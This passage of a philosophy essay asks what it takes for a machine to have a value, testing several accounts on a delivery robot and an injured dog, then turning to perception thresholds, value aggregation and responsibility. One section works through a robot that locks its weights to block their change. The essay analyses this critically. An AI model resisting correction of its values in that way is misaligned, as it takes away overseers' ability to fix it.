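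Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that they never claimed their agents were equal to humans. To refute Pitt, they need only show that an agent's design gives good reason to expect behaviour in line with a value. This is a fair reply, but it means their account covers only how technology can embody a value, which is less than having one.

A functionalist could also require an agent to connect its goals to the values they serve. Montes and colleagues say their proposed agents would not be moral agents because they would pursue goals such as equal pay but could not connect them to the abstract value of gender equality. Only the human designers could make that connection. Even if the goals evolved in a simulation, people would still have to interpret which values they served. This requirement no longer clearly separates people from machines, since the language models in the Deep Value Benchmark matched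 options to values well once researchers had named the values.

### Disposition

On the disposition account, to value something is to be inclined to notice, feel and act in connected ways. Ann's concern for animals includes her alertness to the whimper, her worry, her anger and her decision to stop. An agent that weighs a dog's pain but is no quicker to notice it therefore has only part of the value. The function account requires only that θ guide choice, whether or not it also affects perception.

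Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, model people's ethics as dispositions so that software can act on their behalf. They begin with a standard analysis:

*D*(*x*) ↔ (*S*(*x*) → *M*(*x*))

This means that *x* has the disposition *D* exactly when *x* would do *M* in situation *S*. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. The word "would" matters because an ordinary logical conditional is true whenever its first part is false. With that kind of conditional, a letterbox that is never in a position to help anyone would count as helpful.

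Donati and colleagues use a questionnaire with 13 everyday scenarios to find a person's dispositions. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down as the respondent is leaving, and a clerk starts writing numbers by hand. The respondent says whether she would stop to help and rates four possible reasons from 1 to 5: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, social norms and her own experience. The model describes actions with the same four numbers, so helping the clerk might be (5, 2, 4, 1). Her disposition is a function that takes a situation and the available actions and returns the action she would choose. Her software could use it in situations she was never asked about.

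Philosophers have found several kinds of counterexample to the standard analysis. Something can mask a disposition, as when stress makes a kind person snap at a colleague. The behaviour can also occur without the disposition, as when a man with no interest in dogs stops for one because he hopes for a reward. Other counterexamples involve "finks", which remove a disposition just when it would show itself. If a hacker's program set *w* to zero whenever a dog came into view, the robot would never stop for a dog, even though *w* was 0.5 the rest of the time.

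Donati and colleagues avoid these problems by writing all the relevant conditions into *S*. That works in a model where the designer can specify the situation. It is riskier as a general account of having a value, because someone can always explain away a failure to help by adding another condition. Donati and colleagues presume that something has interfered when a helpful person acts selfishly, but if every failure is explained this way, nobody will ever count as unkind.

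A better reply is that a value involves many tendencies. The man who wants a reward stops for the dog, but he doesn't worry about it afterwards or get angry with people who walk past. To imitate a caring person fully, he would have to reproduce all these tendencies, and it would become harder to say what he lacked. The simple robot has only the tendency to act.

On this account, it is still hard to tell whose value it is. Suppose Ann's software refuses to buy eggs from caged hens because Ann would refuse. The software and Ann share this disposition, but Donati and colleagues treat the ethical profile as Ann's alone. This seems right, but the disposition cannot explain why, since both have it.

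### Endorsement

One explanation is that Ann endorses her concern for hens. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who made this idea central to his work on caring, pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't, so the craving moves him without his endorsing it. A person who cares about animals also wants to go on caring. If she noticed her concern fading, she would be troubled and might try to revive it. The simple robot has no such attitude towards its *w* of 0.5.

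Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses a similar requirement to argue that language models are not moral agents. On this view, an agent is responsible only if it owns its actions as commitments, which a language model does not. Keshet also argues that random variation in a model's output is not choice. A model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one partly at random. If it gives "stop" a probability of 0.8 and "drive on" 0.2, it will leave about one dog in five behind, and those cases will differ from the others only in the random draw.

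The point about randomness is correct but limited, because engineers can make a model always pick the most probable word. Keshet also argues that learned mappings from inputs to outputs fully describe what a model does. But Ann would still have her reasons even if a complete description of her neurons didn't mention them.

The argument about ownership is stronger. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to reject benevolence, it did so in its questionnaire answers. A person who gave up kindness because a note told her to probably never endorsed it. Jin and colleagues produced values that persisted despite contrary prompts, but persistence doesn't establish endorsement, since an addict can have a persistent craving that he doesn't endorse.

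The main difficulty for this account is that people can care about things they do not endorse. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. He does not endorse his concern on reflection, but he clearly cares about Jim.

There may also be a regress, because if *w* needs the support of a higher attitude, that attitude may need support too. A designer could add a second number for how much the robot wants *w* to stay at 0.5, but this would only be another parameter. Frankfurt answers that the regress ends when a person is satisfied with her attitudes and has no wish to change them. But the simple robot has no wish to change anything either, so lacking that wish cannot be enough for having a value.

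A more modest version of the account is easier to defend. Endorsement may explain what makes a value fully one's own, without being necessary for every kind of caring. Véliz (2021) makes a similar point about moral agency in *Moral zombies*. A normally calm person who screams at her partner may not identify with what she did, but she is still a moral agent.

### Feeling

Véliz thinks that having a value requires feeling. She argues that a moral zombie, which gives to charity and protects the vulnerable as a person might but experiences nothing, could not be a moral agent. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know what pain feels like. A robot may take a heavy bag from someone whose arms hurt, but it does so only because it is following an instruction, not because their arms hurt. For an algorithm, she says, values are only "items on a list". She therefore treats Moor's explicit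 and full ethical agents as a single category.

The philosopher Kenneth Himma also links moral agency to consciousness, because he thinks deliberation and understanding require consciousness. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) cites him when it distinguishes machines that align with human values from machines that share them. On Himma's view, a machine would need something like artificial consciousness to share human values.

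The claim about pain is too strong, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still care whether others are in pain. Véliz could reply that these people have suffered in other ways, such as grief or fear. In that case, an agent would need some feelings to have values, but not the same feelings as the beings it cares about.

Semler rejects the requirement altogether. She imagines a sophisticated robot without consciousness and asks which capacity needed for moral agency it would have to lack. It could have beliefs, because beliefs need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport there, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. Similarly, Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. A popular theory defines desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, with no mention of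 feeling.

These examples show that a person can have a particular desire without an accompanying feeling. But Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious people, so the examples don't show that a being with no feelings at all could have desires. Semler traces Thea's desire to a more basic aim, sharing her knowledge, and argues that this aim need not come with a feeling either. But someone who had never been pleased or disappointed by anything might not have formed that aim.

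Other philosophers, writing about how people should treat AI, reject the requirement. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that leading theories of mind and wellbeing imply that some language-model agents have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers with related views. These arguments bear on the question only indirectly, because an agent can have wellbeing without caring about anyone else.

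The answer also depends on what counts as a feeling. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes studying "functional valence", meaning states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, without settling whether those states are conscious. Nobody should use an AI system in a hospital if it is prone to something that works like panic, even if the system felt nothing. If functional feelings are enough for having a value, the feeling account becomes a version of the disposition account.

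If the feelings must be conscious, it is uncertain whether language models have them. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability of consciousness in several kinds of system. It finds that the evidence strongly favours consciousness in chickens and weighs against it in language models, though not decisively.

### Self-maintenance

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the fact that living things can die. An organism must continually produce its own components (autopoiesis), or it dies. Good and bad originate in the difference between conditions that support this process and conditions that threaten it. A bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer, and an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness is a sign of poison. More abstract values, such as fairness, developed on top of these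 simple reactions. Heylighen also holds that values shape perception, since vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores neutral background.

A language model has nothing comparable at stake. Data centre staff keep the power on, and if it failed, the model would do nothing to restore it. Heylighen therefore says current AI has "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values". If a model writes that a message makes it anxious, its weights stay the same, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the anxiety. In a person, distress affects hormones, muscles and later reactions. A robot body would not be enough to change this, because it is mostly inert material and needs only a charged battery.

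However, an agent can have something at stake for itself without caring about others. A bacterium can die, but it has no moral values. People sometimes give up their lives for a value, which is hard to explain if values exist to keep people alive. A designer could make the delivery robot erase its own software whenever its battery ran out. The robot would then have something to lose, but it would care no more about dogs than before.

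Heylighen partly answers this by describing values as a hierarchy in which recent, abstract ones operate alongside older ones. An abstract value could therefore conflict with survival even though it developed from mechanisms that served survival. On this view, self-maintenance may be a precondition for anything to matter to an agent, but that doesn't explain what else the agent needs to care about a dog. Heylighen also doesn't restrict values to biology. He allows that computers may one day simulate self-producing networks, though nobody can yet build one as complex and sensitive as an organism.

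### The halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) makes a more general argument, which applies to machines that infer moral principles from examples. It starts from Alan Turing's theorem that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Passamonti represents a moral decision as working out whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and is consistent with all the agent's earlier moral commitments. Nobody can guarantee in advance that a machine searching for the answer will ever stop. A military drone, for example, might never decide between two actions. He concludes that such machines are not moral agents, because a moral agent must always be able to reach a decision.

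But Turing's theorem rules out only a general test for all programs. Engineers can still write a particular program that always stops. LIDA's deliberation has a timer for this purpose. With a similar timer, the delivery robot would always make a decision, though it might be the wrong one. If it had no answer after ten seconds, it could stop and call an operator.

Some moral questions could still be undecidable. Suppose someone asks a robot whether it may run a program that will injure a person if it ever finishes. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, but we have no reason to think people can either. People also sometimes hesitate until it is too late to help, and they are still moral agents. The halting problem is therefore not a good reason to treat machines differently from people.

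### Turning the dial to zero

Suppose an outsider changes the simple robot's *w* from 0.5 to 0. The robot then drives past an injured dog. It doesn't register a loss or try to restore the old setting. Did it have the value before the change?

On the function account, the robot had the value on Monday, because *w* reliably guided its choices. Losing the value on Tuesday doesn't change that. The disposition account likewise implies that the robot had the tendency to stop, just as a glass may have been fragile before someone toughened it. But the robot had no connected tendencies to notice or feel, so on this account it had at most part of the value.

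On the endorsement account, the robot never had the value, because it had no attitude towards its own setting. On the feeling account, the answer depends on whether the robot felt anything for the dog before the change. Véliz would say it did not. She holds that nobody needs an algorithm's permission to modify or even terminate it, because it has no values of its own. The self-maintenance account also implies that the robot never had the value, because nothing was at stake for it.

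The robot's failure to register a loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a value can also remove whatever would have registered the loss. Some forms of dementia destroy both a person's concern for others and her awareness that anything has changed. She may not miss her old concern, but her family are right to say that she had it.

A fairer test is to tell the agent about the change beforehand. Ann would refuse if someone offered her a pill that would end her concern for animals, whereas the simple robot cannot consider such an offer.

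### Why resistance is not enough

A more sophisticated robot could consider the offer and refuse. Suppose it expects to meet ten injured dogs in the next month. With *w* at 0.5, stopping for each dog is worth 20 × 0.5 − 4 = 6 units of utility, so stopping for all ten is worth 60. If *w* were 0, it would drive past them all. Judged by its present weights, accepting the change would reduce its utility by 60. If locking its settings would reduce utility by only 5, it will lock them.

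This calculation has nothing to do with morality. A robot designed to value left turns would also protect its settings if it expected to lose 60 units' worth of left turns. Any agent that plans ahead and can predict the effects of a change to its goals has some reason to prevent the change. A password-protected file also resists alteration, although it has no values.

Caring does not always lead to resistance either. In Murdoch's example, a mother-in-law, M, becomes fairer to her daughter-in-law, D, because she is willing to question how she sees her. Someone who cares about animals may welcome evidence that she has been helping them badly and change her priorities.

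We learn more from what the resistance depends on. Suppose the city promises that another robot will help every injured dog. A robot whose utility depends on the dogs' pain, whoever relieves it, would lose nothing by letting someone set its *w* to zero. A robot whose goal was to keep *w* at 0.5 would still refuse. The robot's response would therefore show whether its goal concerns the dogs or its own settings. It wouldn't show that the robot endorses the goal, feels anything for the dogs or has anything at stake itself.

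### Three agents compared

The table applies the five accounts to Deshmukh and Srinivasa's payoff-weighting agents, to LIDA and to agents built on language models. The entries for LIDA concern its full design, since nobody has built all of it.

LIDA's design includes states that function as feelings, but it is unclear whether they would be conscious. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, describe the contents of its global workspace as at least functionally conscious. They take seriously the philosopher Steve Torrance's "organic view" that only biological organisms can be sentient. If Torrance is right, a silicon machine could at best work out what others feel, without sharing it. But Wallach and colleagues do not think every moral problem requires empathy.

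Whether LIDA endorses its values is disputed. It can modify a rule whenever the rule comes to its attention, and can revise its emotional responses after reflection, which the payoff-weighting agents cannot do. But revising a response may be ordinary learning rather than a judgement about which values to keep.

Whether language-model agents have values on the function account depends on how reliable the guidance must be, because their priorities can change with the prompt or the framework. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' simulation can die, but that doesn't clearly make them self-maintaining, because their deaths have no effect on the model that generates their actions.

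| Account | Payoff-weighting agent | LIDA, as designed | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Yes: weights on others' payoffs guide its choices | Yes: feelings guide its choice of action | Disputed: its priorities vary with prompt and framework |
| Disposition | In part: it acts, but has no connected tendencies to notice or feel | Disputed: it links noticing and acting, but its feelings may be only functional | Disputed: few tests separate what it notices from what it does |
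| Endorsement | No: it has no attitude towards its weights | Disputed: it can revise its rules and emotional responses | Disputed: it can discuss its values, but may not own them |
| Feeling | No | Disputed: its feelings may not be conscious | Disputed: the evidence against consciousness is not decisive |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No: the model has nothing at stake, even if a simulated agent can die |

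## What follows for building ethically motivated machines

An ethically motivated agent acts well because of its own values, without an outside constraint forcing it to. Whether any machine could be one depends on what it takes to have a value, which is disputed. Before that dispute is settled, the designer of the delivery robot has to decide which part of the robot a concern for animals should affect, how many beings that concern should cover and who may change it.

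### Where the value should act

The main reason to build a value into perception is that nobody can list in advance every situation in which it matters. The rule about injured animals, for example, did not cover the bird caught in netting. But if the robot's concern for animals raises the priority of anything that moves like an animal in trouble, the robot records the bird and can then work out what to do or ask an operator.

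Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, start moral reasoning at the same point and divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. Evaluation identifies the morally relevant factors and compares the options on them, assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, and decision selects one. In their example, a content moderation system must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If the system detects only a naked child, it will remove the picture, whatever rules it has about preserving history.

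The same mechanism creates the danger. Suppose the robot gives each shape a signal between 0 and 1 for how strongly the camera image suggests an animal. It multiplies the signal by the weight it gives animals, and the shape enters deliberation only if the result exceeds 0.3. The injured dog has a signal of 0.6. If the weight is 0.4, the dog scores 0.24 and never enters deliberation, so the robot's rule against harming animals doesn't apply, even if the wheels are about to run over the dog's paw. If the weight is 0.6, the dog scores 0.36 and the rule applies. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how much weight the robot gives animals, even if the designer meant it to apply regardless.

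This failure is hard to find afterwards. Suppose the robot passes 100 dogs, 30 of them score above 0.3, and it obeys the rule with all 30. An auditor who reads the deliberation log will find perfect compliance, because the log omits the other 70 dogs.

One remedy is to set a minimum weight. The robot notices the dog with a signal of 0.6 if the weight is above 0.5, so a minimum of 0.55 would be enough. But a dog partly behind a parked bicycle, with a signal of 0.25, would need a weight above 1.2. Higher weights also make the robot mistake more things for animals, such as a bin bag with an animal signal of 0.35 once the weight passes about 0.86. If the robot uses the same weight when it chooses, the minimum also raises the priority of animals over parcels, perhaps more than the designer wants. The designer would do better to use one number for noticing animals and another for their moral weight,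 and to put the minimum only on the first.

She could instead add a separate detector to list every being the robot might affect, with its sensitivity unaffected by the robot's values. If the weighted filter misses 40% of dogs, the detector misses 10%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. But they probably use the same camera and will both fail in fog, so the true figure could be as high as 10%. The detector also limits wishful thinking, because the robot's values can draw attention to a dog but cannot remove it from the list. Someone still has to make a moral choice about which beings the detector lists, such as whether to include pigeons or wasps.

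Whichever remedy she chooses, engineers can test it with paired scenes that differ only in the entity. They could show the robot the same street twice, once with a dog and once with a child lying in the same place, and compare what it records before it chooses an action. Suppose it records the child in 95 of 100 scenes and the dog in 60. Some of this gap may come from the camera, because dogs are smaller and lie lower, so the engineers should repeat the test with equal weights for both. If the robot now records the dog 85 times and the child still 95 times, the weights caused 25 points of the original 35-point gap and the rest of the vision system caused 10. Such tests only cover beings that someone thought to include, so a robot could pass with dogs and still overlook hedgehogs.

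### How wide concern should be

A robot that considers more beings has less time to think about each one. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, try to make this trade-off precise. They represent a moral situation as a graph, with a node for each morally relevant entity and a link wherever one entity's state directly affects another's. Welfare at a given moment is

*U* = Σ ψ*ᵥ*(*sᵥ*) + Σ ψ*ᵤᵥ*(*sᵤ*, *sᵥ*)

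The first sum covers the entities and the second covers the links. Each *s* is an entity's state, and each ψ (psi) converts states into welfare. The value of a course of action is the welfare it produces at every future moment, with later moments counting for less.

An agent with unlimited resources would calculate this value exactly. A limited agent simplifies in two ways. It sorts entities into groups and has to treat all members of a group alike, and it looks only *H* steps ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call *H* the depth of its reasoning. Breadth, *b*, is the number of groups plus the number of links between them. The agent's moral regret is how much worse its choice turns out than the unlimited agent's choice. Its costs must stay within a budget *B*:

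α*b* + β*bHᵖ* ≤ *B*

Here α is the amount of resources needed to represent each group or link, β is the amount needed to simulate it, and *p*, which is at least 1, determines how fast these amounts rise with depth.

Suppose α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 120. If the robot considers only the dog and its owner, there are two entities and one link, so *b* is 3 and the robot can look 39 steps ahead. With ten entities that all affect one another, there are 45 links, *b* is 55, and the robot can look one step ahead. With 15 such entities, the robot uses the whole budget to represent them and cannot look ahead.

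When the budget is large compared with α*b*, the maximum depth is proportional to *b* to the power −1/*p*. Kanwal and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law, but it follows directly from the cost formula, which they chose because it is easy to work with. They did not measure these costs in people or machines.

They illustrate the trade-off with a simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or also sanction the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. A moderator who looks two steps ahead prefers to sanction all three (a value of −0.088 against −0.297). One who looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists (−0.581 against −0.715), which is also the better choice in the long run. If the moderator puts the connector in the same group as the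 extremists, it cannot sanction the extremists alone, and looking further ahead does not help. So an agent with the right welfare function and perfect knowledge of the consequences can still act wrongly because of how it groups people.

This supports the point about thresholds, but the formal model does not quite cover the overlooked dog. Kanwal and colleagues describe breadth as the range of entities an agent treats as morally relevant. In their mathematics, however, every entity belongs to some group and its welfare always counts, so breadth measures only how finely the agent distinguishes between entities. A robot that lumps all the world's animals together has a breadth of 1, while a robot that considers two particular dogs and ignores every other animal has a breadth of at least 2.

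The rule that chooses breadth and depth for each situation also has a problem, because it takes the full state of the world as its input. A robot would need to know that the dog was there before it could decide whether to represent it. In practice, the robot could start by listing everything present, without any links or look-ahead. Listing ten entities this way would use 10 of the same budget of 120, and the robot could then look 35 steps ahead for the dog and its owner, instead of 39. On these assumptions, reasoning about how many beings all affect one another uses up the budget, while noticing them takes little of it.

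Kanwal and colleagues also reinterpret ethical theories as ways of allocating the budget, though they call the results caricatures. A utilitarian agent considers many beings fairly simply, while a contractualist agent examines the objections of a few people in depth. A virtue-ethical agent does no look-ahead and relies on a learned policy whose parameters store dispositions from past experience. Settings that shape perception work similarly. The robot did the work during training, so it can respond quickly, but it may respond badly to a scene unlike its training scenes.

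They conclude that artificial systems that imitate human moral judgements may reproduce human limits. They prefer to design systems whose moral reasoning expands as their resources grow, and to judge each system's moral competence relative to its resources and setting. This advice is sensible for an agent whose values are already right, which their model assumes. But if the dog scores 0.24 because the robot gives animals a low weight, doubling the robot's computing power will not make it consider the dog.

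### Who sets the values

The simplest arrangement is for the designer to set each weight and for the robot not to change it. Anyone can then look up the weight and object to it. But designers often want a city's residents to decide, which means combining their views. Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing how to combine them is itself a moral choice. Suppose 60% of residents would give animals a weight of 0.7 and 40% would give them 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the dog scores exactly 0.3 and does not get in. The median is 0.7, so the dog scores 0.42 and does. Someone also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and the dogs affected by the result cannot vote on it.

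Fixed weights also go out of date, so a system has to adapt, but slowly. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, want systems to follow changes in people's values over long periods, for instance as concern about the environment grows, but warn against reading too much into short-term behaviour. An employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because her manager told her to, and an assistant that lowered its estimate of how much she values honesty would be wrong.

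#### Planning under moral uncertainty

Stakeholders may also disagree about which moral theory to use. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets owners, regulators and affected people choose several theories and rank them, with ties where they are unsure. The planner then uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which the agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome.

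An outcome of one plan is open to objection under a theory if, by that theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects when the agent chose. A reasonable risk that turns out badly therefore does not count as a wrong decision. The objection fails if the original plan is better by a higher-ranked theory. For each plan, the planner adds up the remaining objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Kolker and colleagues call this total the plan's non-acceptability, and the planner selects the plan with the lowest.

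One test of the planner used a well-known dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery arrives in 200 minutes. His neighbour Carla has some, but she may die without it. When the two lives ranked equally, the planner chose to have Hal take Carla's insulin, a plan with a non-acceptability score of 0.109. When Carla's life ranked higher, the planner had Hal wait at home, and when Hal's ranked higher, it had him take the insulin. Both of these plans scored 0. When a ban on stealing was added at the same rank as the two lives, the planner still had Hal take the insulin, but the score rose to 0.237.

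In another run, stealing was acceptable if Hal compensated Carla. He left the largest sum he could, and the score was 0.147. Kolker and colleagues present this as a partial recovery from 0.237. But in this run, Hal's life was also ranked above Carla's. That change alone had lowered the score from 0.109 to 0, so we can't tell from these results how much the compensation helped.

The planner also allows for goals that have nothing to do with morality. It has a budget for how much it can spend before it reaches its goal. Without one, a system that manages a firm's investments might give to charity until the firm went bankrupt. A delivery robot would need a similar limit, or it might keep stopping to help animals and never deliver its parcels.

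This approach makes disagreement explicit, and people can see how a different ranking would change the decision. But so far it works only on small problems. The insulin case had 286 combinations of state and time, and Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially. The approach also applies the theories only to possible states that the researchers listed. If a robot's list of states leaves out the dog, the dog's welfare can't affect the decision under any of the theories, however the stakeholders rank them.

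#### Agents that form their own moral beliefs

In a more ambitious design, the agent revises its own values. It has a model of the world, a number for how good each state is, and a mental workspace for reasoning. The designer chooses only the starting numbers. As the agent learns, it forms beliefs about what matters. When it notices that its actions conflict with those beliefs, it changes the numbers and its habits to match. A language model could do something similar with human help. People would ask it what training objective would produce a more ethical model, train a new model with that objective, and repeat.

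This design is attractive because it could allow moral progress. If engineers had fixed a machine's values 500 years ago, it might still approve of witch-hunts, whereas an agent that could question its values might have come to reject the practice. Such an agent's values might also be harder to tamper with, because many connected beliefs would support them.

But nothing guarantees that revision will improve the agent's values. Two agents with different initial parameters may never agree. It is also not obvious what evidence an agent could use to check a moral belief, whereas it can check a belief about the weather by looking outside. Some of its beliefs may come from human moral intuitions, which people also revise.

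Values that shape perception can also keep a robot from getting the evidence it would need to correct them. At a weight of 0.4, only dogs with a signal above 0.75 enter the robot's deliberation, so the robot learns about animals from the most visible ones. Suppose its experience with these few dogs leads it to lower the weight to 0.3. A dog would now need a signal above 1, which is impossible. The robot will never consider another dog, so no later encounter with one can lead it to raise the weight again.

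The robot might still change its mind by reading about animals or talking to people, which is a good reason to let it do both. It would be safer for the robot to propose changes and for people to approve them after running the paired scenes. The detector should stay outside the robot's control, so that the robot cannot stop detecting the beings whose treatment it is reconsidering.

### The case against building moral agents

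All of this assumes that someone should build such machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) think that machine ethicists have not justified building them, and want no further commercial development until they have. Their criticism is of robots that reason morally about matters beyond safety and security without real-time human input.

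Some machine ethicists say that such robots are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that working in a morally important setting is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and reports them to the operator, who makes the decision.

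They give a similar answer to the argument that moral reasoning would prevent harm. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors closing on people, and lawnmowers have guards over the blades. If a machine is too unpredictable to be safe, people can restrict where they use it. They add that calling a machine "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

This is convincing for many products. The delivery robot can brake for anything in its path, as a lift door does, without knowing whether it is a dog or a sack. Helping the dog is harder, because the robot has to recognise that the dog needs help. van Wynsberghe and Robbins could say that the robot should just alert an operator, who would do the moral reasoning. But the robot still needs a threshold for what is worth an alert, and if the dog falls below it, the operator will never hear about the dog. So the robot's perception needs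 moral parameters even if the moral reasoning is left to people.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend building artificial moral agents but want to decide case by case which kinds suit which purposes. They answer the objection that nobody can define ethics for a computer by pointing out that programmers could not write down how to play Go expertly either, yet computers learned to do it. This comparison is weak because a computer can learn Go from which side wins, and moral dilemmas usually have no such clear result. They have a better answer to the objection that people disagree about ethics. People broadly agree on some matters, including much of medical ethics and the rules of war, and a machine that works in one such area does not need a complete moral theory.

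They also reply to the worry that moral machines could no longer serve people because keeping them as slaves would be wrong. They argue that a simple machine that makes moral judgements in one narrow area has no important moral status, and that most robots, such as vacuum cleaners, need no moral abilities at all. They accept that conscious machines with free will would deserve rights like ours, but see this as a reason to treat such machines well rather than never create them.

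*Acceptable Misalignment* rejects moral agents for a different reason. Even if engineers could build a machine with its own values, those values might differ from ours, so the original problem would return. Encoding human values will not work perfectly either, because the people who choose the values may not represent everyone, values conflict and change, and no encoding captures all their exceptions. Developers should therefore plan for mistakes, as playground builders do when they put soft ground under a climbing frame.

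On this view, people may accept the remaining risk only if it is limited and justified, and if they can revise that judgement later. A low average error rate is not enough, because it can seem tolerable even when the rate for one group is much higher. For example, if small, dark dogs make up 10% of all dogs, and the robot misses 15% of them but only 0.5% of the others, it misses about 2% of dogs overall. *Acceptable Misalignment* compares robots to animals, which people live with safely because they can anticipate roughly what an animal might do. It recommends introducing robots in stages, with tests in public settings before private ones, so that developers can stop or adapt if new risks appear.

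This is good advice for designers of moral agents too. It still requires someone to choose values, by deciding which harms matter and whose risk is acceptable. But it gives that decision to people, who can discuss it in public, and does not rely on the robot to get every case right.

### Who is responsible for the settings

On most of these views, people remain responsible for what the machine does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the view that designers should keep responsibility "tethered to humans" and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that people will own robots and so must answer for them. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of a system's moral theories to the stakeholders who approve it before deployment.

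The case for holding whoever chose the settings responsible is stronger when those settings affect what the robot perceives. If the dog was filtered out before the robot deliberated, the robot could not weigh its pain, and it makes little sense to blame the robot for deciding badly. Whoever chose a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3 decided, perhaps without realising it, which dogs the rule would protect.

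Several people may share that responsibility. Language models can show different values in different agent frameworks, so a company that moves a model to a new framework may change the model's values without modifying the model itself. That company should repeat the paired-scene tests rather than rely on the developer's results. The designer of an agent that revises itself may not foresee the particular change that causes harm, but she decided to allow revision and chose what the agent could change without approval.

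In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders partly disagreed, arguing that even a machine without a mind can be a moral agent. They separated accountability from responsibility. A machine can be the source of a wrong, and people can modify, disconnect or delete it in response, but it is not to blame as a person would be. This distinction is useful when no single person intended the harm, but it leaves open who should compensate the victim.

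A stronger objection would apply to a machine that could tell right from wrong and choose between them. *Acceptable Misalignment* accepts that such a machine would have duties and that people could hold it accountable for neglecting them, but doubts that anyone can build one. Semler's argument that moral agency does not require consciousness makes the possibility less remote. Even then, the machine could be responsible only for how it treated the beings it could notice. Its makers would still be responsible if they had set the threshold so high that it never saw the dog.
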